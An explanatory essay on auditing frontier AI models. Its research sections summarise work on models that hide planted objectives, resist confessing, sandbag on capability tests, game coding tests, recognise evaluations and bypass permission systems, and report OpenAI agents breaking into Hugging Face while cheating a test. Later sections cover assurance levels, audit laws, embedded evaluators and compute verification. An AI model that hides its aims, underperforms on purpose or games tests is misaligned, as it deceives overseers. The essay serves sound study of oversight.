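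White-box access gives auditors better ways to search a model. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would shift the output, and use them to construct inputs that make the model fail. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. They can also use interpretability tools to look for information the model has learned.

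Only the interpretability tools depend on understanding what the model's internals mean. Computing gradients and fine-tuning require access to the weights but not that understanding, so Casper and colleagues' argument for access could hold even if interpretability contributed nothing. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, all of which an auditor can read without access to the model itself.

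One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently depending on whether users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only try many prompts and look for differences. White-box access also lets her fit a probe to the model's activations. If the probe can't tell the two kinds of user apart, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers to their politics.

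But this test would rarely reassure anyone about a modern chatbot. If a user mentions that he is conservative and later asks the model what he said, the model can answer correctly, so the information must be somewhere in its activations. Finding it there with a probe doesn't show that it affects the model's other answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than stronger access, and show what the system does rather than what someone infers from its parts. But they show this only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the model behaves the same way when it detects a test. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access.

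### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a problem in a model and others try to find it. In early 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. If it gives higher scores to answers with needless decimal places, for example, the model being trained can learn to add them.

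Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers trained the objective into the model and how they repeated the process on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models like answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote.
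2. They trained the model to act on most of these biases in its answers, leaving out a few as a test.
3. They had another AI try to make the model confess, then trained it to resist. One of the invented biases was that reward models punish answers that admit to flaws in training, so the model could serve its objective by hiding it.

The replicated model also exploited the biases left out of the second stage. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

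*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the original model's objective. But this doesn't show that any of them needed to look inside the model, because there were clues elsewhere.

Some of these clues came from unusual prompts. When researchers had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the biases. When they had it continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% did. At that rate, an auditor who drew 20 samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing text, though she would still have to notice it. Both techniques are black-box, but they require more control over the prompt's format than an ordinary chat window allows.

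In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, which also contained clues. The interpretability tools and the search engine were both key to winning. In another example, the agent used its interpretability tools to find signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did.

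The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used to test it.

The game was also easier for auditors than a real audit would be. Somebody had written documents describing the biases, and a search engine could find those documents. The sparse autoencoder in the original game's interpretability audit had also been trained on them. If a model developed a bad aim by itself during training, probably no document would describe it.

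The replication is a harder case for black-box methods. After the third stage of training, the Llama model almost never confessed, and the two prompting techniques that had worked on the original failed almost completely. The researchers then looked at the features of an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder that were most active in the model's answers. One of the top 20 was active just where the model exploited a bias, for instance when it put a country's population in brackets or added a film recommendation, and also on the invented documents.

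An auditor might still have missed it. In ordinary text, the feature is active mainly on technical and scientific writing, including chemistry, so an automatic label would probably have been something like "technical content". The auditor would have had to notice that the feature also kept appearing next to population figures and film recommendations, and ask why. The researchers already knew the answer when they looked, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

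### Finding models that hide their abilities

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is "sandbagging". This is a serious problem for auditors because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which one team prepared five models and gave them to a team of three or four auditors. Two of the models hid their abilities on some tests. The other three were honest, though some had odd but harmless habits.

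The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers.

The auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had followed the probes, which correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbagging models on many of the tests. But the harmless habits set off false alarms, and the auditors had no good way to tell which alarms were real, so they relied mostly on the transcripts.

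The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They could train a model on a few correct solutions from a stronger model and see whether its score jumped, which would suggest that it had been underperforming on purpose. This exposed the sandbagger they had recommended, and they raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They still got only two models out of five right, partly because they ran out of time to train some models on the relevant tests.

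Later analysis showed that training on a single correct solution to a question from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so a higher score wasn't proof of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure what a model can do doesn't need proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models this way before testing them, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

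The method that worked best required permission to train the model but no understanding of its activations. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but auditors may not need to hold the weights to do it. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

The evidence comes from one team of auditors, and the other team had trained its models directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it might write those reasons down, or harder to catch, because it might resist the extra training.

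### AuditBench

Auditing games are hard to repeat with human auditors, who can't play again once they have learned the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them.

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with four models trained for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. All the models learned this by imitating evasive answers, and half were also penalised for confessing.

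The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model in each set-up, with ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. These are some of the success rates:

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
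| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they don't look inside the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling forces it to start its answer with particular words. Neither helped until the researchers added a second model that wrote a large and varied set of prompts and returned all the results to the agent. Without the second model, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available.

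The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the model had been trained:

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Effect of white-box tools compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point either way |
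| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

These effects average about zero across the four groups. Steering towards honesty lowers the average a lot, and the other four tools must have added around three points between them on average. The logit lens and sparse autoencoder helped little in any group, so most of this gain came from activation oracles and from steering towards confessing.

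Tools made the agent worse when they gave it false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they weren't guilty of, and the agent wasted time investigating it. The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A tool can reveal the right evidence when tested alone and still not help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

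The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the white-box tools. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper model wrote new prompts for each investigation and the agent could give it hints about what to look for. Part of the black-box advantage may therefore come from better prompts, and an activation oracle might do better on prompts written for the specific investigation.

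More capable agents might also make better use of the tools, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 got no benefit from similar tools in prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. They had chosen those tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. In those games, researchers had trained the behaviours into the model, whereas the behaviours in the new experiments arose without anyone planting them. The task was also different, so the result doesn't prove that the earlier gains depended on planted behaviours, but it is a reason not to assume that they carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists making mechanistic tools clearly useful to automated investigators as an open challenge.

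### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on what a new model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. Anthropic has used both black-box and white-box methods to prepare the cards for its Claude models. For Claude 4, an agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found several of the behaviours in the card, including what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In a test on models with planted behaviours, the same agent found seven out of ten. It used only conversations, though a person then had to review many transcripts.

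Internal evidence mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose perfect scores got worse when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. Someone who saw only the original scores might have concluded that training had fixed the problem. The researchers measured how steering changed the model's behavior, so they didn't have to trust anyone's interpretation of an activation.

More recent cards also make claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, give two examples. One is the claim that the model regarded its bypass of a permission system as legitimate, and the other is that it knew the code it wrote to clean up after itself was concealing misbehaviour. Both claims rest partly on tools that turn activations into words.

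The claim about permissions is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, and reading an activation doesn't establish this. Researchers could test it by forbidding the bypass in the prompt and seeing whether the model still does it, but this might also change other things, such as how cautious the model is in general. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that people should treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

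They also point out that most case studies in system cards omit what a careful reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. A tool that confirms what the transcript already suggests has some value, but much less than one that reveals something new. A developer could easily tell the two apart by having a person or a model write down conclusions from the transcript before seeing the tool's output.

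Readers may find it hard to spot errors in descriptions of a model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment in which a model had to tell the true description of an activation from a false one. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the false description was of a different activation. When the false description was a copy of the true one with one, two or four claims made false in fluent English, the model chose correctly only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could therefore see that a description clearly fits the conversation and still miss that its most important claim is wrong.

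The tools are getting better at some of the jobs that system cards require. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether natural language autoencoders could detect when a model silently made something up or was misled by a hint. The results improved after several changes, including letting the autoencoders use multiple layers and text positions.

Anthropic has also tested its whole audit process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent examined five models. They caught all three that sabotaged Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about whether the process would catch a model that tries to conceal its aims.

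Auditors often rely on a model's written reasoning, which is easier to read than its activations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a model's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring. This makes a reliable method for looking inside the model more valuable, though the existing internal methods are no more reliable than before.

### The marginal gain

White-box tools can look better than they are when they are compared with a weak black-box audit. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how models behave, addresses this by giving white-box and black-box methods the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model's explanations are truthful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method.

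For one AuditBench behaviour, the gain from internal access depends heavily on what it is compared with. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. For the version that learned this from documents and learned to hide it by imitation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with either prefilling or text completion, which don't need internal access, as long as the helper model wrote the prompts. For the models that praised Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

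The Sonnet 4.5 result is the best example of an internal method revealing something that a developer's ordinary tests had missed. In the sandbagging game, white-box access helped most when the auditors used it to train the models, and the probes would also have helped if the auditors had known when to trust them. In the replicated auditing game, an internal feature provided a clue where prompting failed.

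AuditBench so far gives little support to the hope that internal methods will take over when models become too good at hiding things from questioners. In the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Both kinds of tool failed on these models, even though such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a real hidden aim would.

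The replicated model would allow a more direct test, because the known prompting tricks fail on it and its internals contain at least one clue. Researchers could give it to two groups of auditors who don't know the answer. Both groups would have the same budget, but only one would have access to the model's activations.

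## Which parts of an audit system can be built now?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. A month later, six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware and office space at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Neither company needed better interpretability tools to make or keep this promise.

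An audit system has at least seven parts, and interpretability matters for only some of them. The lead times below are rough estimates, counted from late 2026 and based on how long recent laws and contracts took and on forecasts by Brundage and colleagues.

| Part | Lead time | Does it need advances in interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | One or two months by contract, about 18 months under Illinois law | No |
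| Secure inspection of weights | Weeks on the developer's premises, a year or more for a system that works without trust | No, although better tools would make the access more useful |
| Records of training and deployment | Months for ordinary logs, late 2027 at the earliest for logs nobody can forge | No |
| Testing standards | Months for company procedures and many dangerous abilities, unknown for hidden aims | Yes, for claims about a model's aims or beliefs |
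| Trained and independent auditors | Months to assemble a team of existing evaluators, years to build a profession | No, apart from a few specialist jobs |
| Liability | At least one legislative session | No |
| Publication of findings | Immediate, if the contract allows it | No |

### What an auditor can claim

Readers of an audit need to know how much to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's own account.

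| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a claim she could make | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | In three weeks of testing, she found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
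| AAL-2 | Some access to model internals, plus staff interviews and computing records, for months | She reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything, for years | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
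| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says its staff tested a model for dangerous abilities before approving its release. An AAL-1 auditor would run some tests of her own and otherwise accept the company's account. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read the records of the release decision. At AAL-3, she would watch the company make its next release decision.

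In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-3 would become achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided significant investment began soon.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking a treaty. The auditor would need chips that can prove what they have been running and a way to detect tampering with them. She would also need several audit teams with no shared dependencies, so that one compromised team couldn't spoil the result. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the two highest levels was feasible yet.

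Most of the missing evidence concerns computers and organisations. At AAL-3, auditors are also supposed to do comprehensive interpretability research on the company's models, but existing methods limit how well they can do it. An AAL-4 audit could therefore rule out almost any deception by the company and still not determine whether the model is deceiving the company.

### Letting auditors inspect the weights

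Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so a developer has good reason not to send them to an auditor. The auditor can instead write a test that runs on a machine in the developer's building, so that only the results leave. The developer can also limit the size of those results. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If each session can release at most 10 megabytes, a thief would need 20,000 sessions to get the whole model out.

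The auditor worries instead that the machine might not hold the model customers use. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to develop statistical signatures to check this. She could send a few thousand prompts to both models and compare how often each gives a particular answer. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, she can conclude that the models or their safeguards aren't the same, without knowing why either model answers as it does.

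Working on the developer's premises also protects against thieves who target the auditor. METR reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Some information may be too sensitive to show even to a visiting auditor, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could summarise it for her. But AI analysis can be unreliable, as an investigation of OpenAI showed. In July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"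 doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An auditor who sees only a summary can't check the original for such mistakes.

### What the laws require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Under SB 315, each "large frontier developer" must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page also lists requirements for access and for publishing the results.

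The law requires each developer to write a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. An auditor could check most of this with documents, interviews and test records, and none of it requires knowledge of the model's internals. But a developer could pass the audit with a framework that relies on weak tests, so passing wouldn't show that its model is safe.

California has chosen a voluntary system. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, according to the bill's author in a California State Senate release. Under the July version analysed by the California State Assembly, these organisations could check a system against state law or an "advanced safety standard". A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version would have let the state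 investigate auditors and remove them from the registry for violations, according to the digest on CalMatters.

The EU's AI Act relies on a regulator instead of a yearly audit. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This right of access is stronger than an American auditor's under a voluntary contract, but the Commission has to decide to use it.

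| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | What do outsiders check? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law and internal controls | 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, developers choose whether to take part | AI systems and models, by designated organisations | January 2027 for SB 813 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission asks | Compliance and systemic risks | August 2026, under the Act as adopted |
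| White House accord | No | The companies' safety controls | Signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | No | Whatever each contract covers | October and November 2026 |

In the White House accord, leading AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A June 2026 executive order also created a voluntary process that lets the US government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reports. By September, the government hadn't published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders couldn't judge the standard it set. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

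Requiring independent auditors by law can't quickly create them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies.

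Legislators also need to work on liability. An auditor who breaks a model's safeguards to test them may violate the developer's terms of use or the law. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours, which would protect auditors only if they follow established good practice. If the protection also covered carelessness, an auditor would have little to lose by going easy on a client. Developers face legal risk as well. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts can order a company to hand over records even if it never agreed to an audit.

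### What has happened since October 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that companies use internally long before release.

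Anthropic gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. This arrangement is closest to AAL-2, because an AAL-3 auditor would have authority to examine anything. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

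On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the result of a project at Anthropic that began before the pledge. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR received sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. Outsiders could use all of these to challenge a company's conclusions without interpreting the models' activations.

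The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument, but such redactions may leave the findings of greatest public interest with the least public evidence. METR did at least have the right to say that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them.

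OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring.
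- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals during training.

Goodfire's project is the only one of the four built around interpretability, and it is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. This may be very useful to OpenAI, but it does less to inform anyone else.

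The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may discourage someone who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects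 to deepen these relationships.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using it to hold back an embarrassing report indefinitely.

### Checking an agreement to slow down

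Dario Amodei has called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. If several companies agreed to this, each would worry that the others were cheating. An auditor could check part of the agreement by measuring how much computation each company uses, because training a large model takes many chips running for a long time.

Suppose companies agree that no training run may use more than 10^27 operations, and one of them has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second. Running all its chips at full speed, the company would need about 116 days to reach the limit.

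In 30 days, those chips have 72 million hours of running time between them. If the company's logs account for 70 million, the other 2 million could have performed at most

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 7.2 × 10^24 operations,

which is less than 1% of the limit. With gaps of this size, the company would need more than 11 years to complete a forbidden run in secret.

The logs might be false. The company could record a training run as work for customers, or claim that a large run was a small one. To check a training log, the auditor can have the company save copies of the weights as training proceeds. She picks a stretch at random, starts from one saved copy, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks that she arrives at the next copy. If 1% of the stretches were false and each check worked perfectly, 299 checks would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. The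 company's own records supply these test cases, so they are easy to get, unlike the 299 models with known hidden aims.

She compares numbers and never has to ask what they mean, which is why interpretability has so little to add. But several parts of the scheme remain untested at the scale of an AI company facing a determined cheat:

- *Repeating the calculation.* Different chips can give slightly different results, so the auditor has to allow for small differences without letting the company hide something in them.
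- *Proof from the chip.* In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of what it ran. Someone who extracts the key can forge the record. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose taking some chips apart to look for tampering.
- *Undeclared chips.* No log covers a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. She would have to look for it through purchase records, electricity use and inspections. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted computing power.

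Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot AAL-3 audits and later AAL-4 audits, so that auditors find problems before a treaty depends on the audits.

Limiting computation would not stop researchers from making progress by getting more out of the same chips, and better hardware wouldn't solve this problem. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. To check a promise about the pace of development, an auditor would need to know what caused the speedup, which Anthropic chose not to publish. Companies could show an auditor the evidence privately, but rivals would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

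### Could early standards do harm?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks people may be discussing how to verify and audit safety before they know how to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

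A bad standard could make this worse. Suppose a law written in early 2025 had required models to pass a fixed set of tests for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently did well on Anthropic's own tests by recognising them, might well have passed these too. By the time anyone noticed the problem, developers would have designed their training around the tests and auditors would have built businesses on running them, so both would have reasons to resist changing them.

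The usual reply is that a standard can specify the evidence a developer must provide instead of naming a test. For instance, it could require evidence that the developer's tests would still work on a model that recognises them. Developers could start with steering and adopt better methods as researchers invent them, without any change to the standard. Regulators can also plan for revision. Illinois requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues would have an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

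This answers the objection to fixed tests better than it answers Cotra. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a flexible standard leaves more of that decision to auditors the developer may be paying. Where the science is unsettled, honest auditors would often have to report that nobody can yet support the developer's claim. Legislators should make sure auditors are allowed to reach this conclusion and that a developer can't replace them with someone more agreeable.

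Waiting also holds back research, because researchers need evidence from inside the companies to develop better tests. Cotra wants developers to make more of that evidence public. Access and publication rules can help with this, and they are much less likely to become obsolete than a particular test. The case for starting early is strongest for records, because nobody can recreate evidence that a developer has thrown away. Illinois already requires developers to keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A similar rule for model weights would be cheap to follow, since one hundred saved copies of a 200-gigabyte model take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. An auditor in 2030 could then examine those copies with whatever interpretability tools exist.

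## Did earlier technologies have to wait for the research beneath them?

Lawyers, security engineers and auditors can build much of an audit system before interpretability matures. It is harder to decide whether to start on tools that would check what a model believes or wants. Earlier technologies offer some evidence, because engineers have often had to choose between building with what they knew and waiting to learn more.

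### Bush and Stokes

The best-known case for putting research first is *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president by Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office. Bush claimed that scientists do basic research, the search for general laws of nature, without thinking about practical uses, and that this research sets the pace of technological progress. These claims became the basis of the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, and finally production. If the linear model is right, a funder who wants better verification tools should pay for interpretability research and wait.

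The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, argued that this picture leaves out a lot. Louis Pasteur sought a fundamental understanding of microbes by studying spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. His work has no single place on a scale from basic to applied research, because it belongs at both ends. Stokes therefore classified research by two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the structure of the atom, Thomas Edison sought only a practical use in his work on electric lighting, and Pasteur sought both.

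Technology can also come first and give scientists something to explain. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for his work on the physics of surfaces in General Electric's electronic components, which no scientist had seen before the company made them. The company also got valuable patents. Interpretability is a similar kind of science, since the networks it studies didn't exist until engineers trained them. But builders don't always investigate what they find. Edison noticed an odd effect in a heated filament, recorded it and went back to working on light bulbs. Stokes thinks Edison might have shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed it up.

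Stokes describes scientific understanding and technical know-how as two "loosely coupled" trajectories. Each can advance for years without the other, and sometimes one changes the course of the other. His account is more realistic than the linear model, but a funder can't learn from it how often a tool has to wait for a scientific finding. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure that.

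### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. They traced each contribution back to one or more "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 710 events.

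The project's leaders classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from basic research with no intended use. More than 85% of the technology events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem.

The teams counted only contributions made after 1945, so this result is weaker evidence against Bush than it looks. Every guided missile relies on Newton's laws, which would have added nothing to the total. Project Hindsight acknowledges this limit and warns against using its figures to judge the value of all scientific knowledge. It notes that engineers absorb older research through their degrees and handbooks, and says it is unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without the theory of electrons in solids. The teams also usually had only about three months per system, and probably found between a third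 and a half of the events that a more thorough search would have identified.

One finding especially relevant to AI funders is that at least three projects, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, began after someone gave a mistaken assurance that the necessary knowledge was already available. For Lance, about 41% of the events happened after development had started. The engineers had extrapolated from experience, and more advanced designs required more extrapolation.

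All three systems were completed anyway, so the engineers got the missing knowledge along the way. But the study looked only at research that people later used. A weapon that engineers abandoned because they never found the missing knowledge wouldn't have been in the sample.

### TRACES and the look-back period

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces five innovations back to their scientific origins: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. Some of these origins date to the 1850s. About 70% of the events it traces were "nonmission" research, which scientists did for knowledge rather than for a particular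 application.

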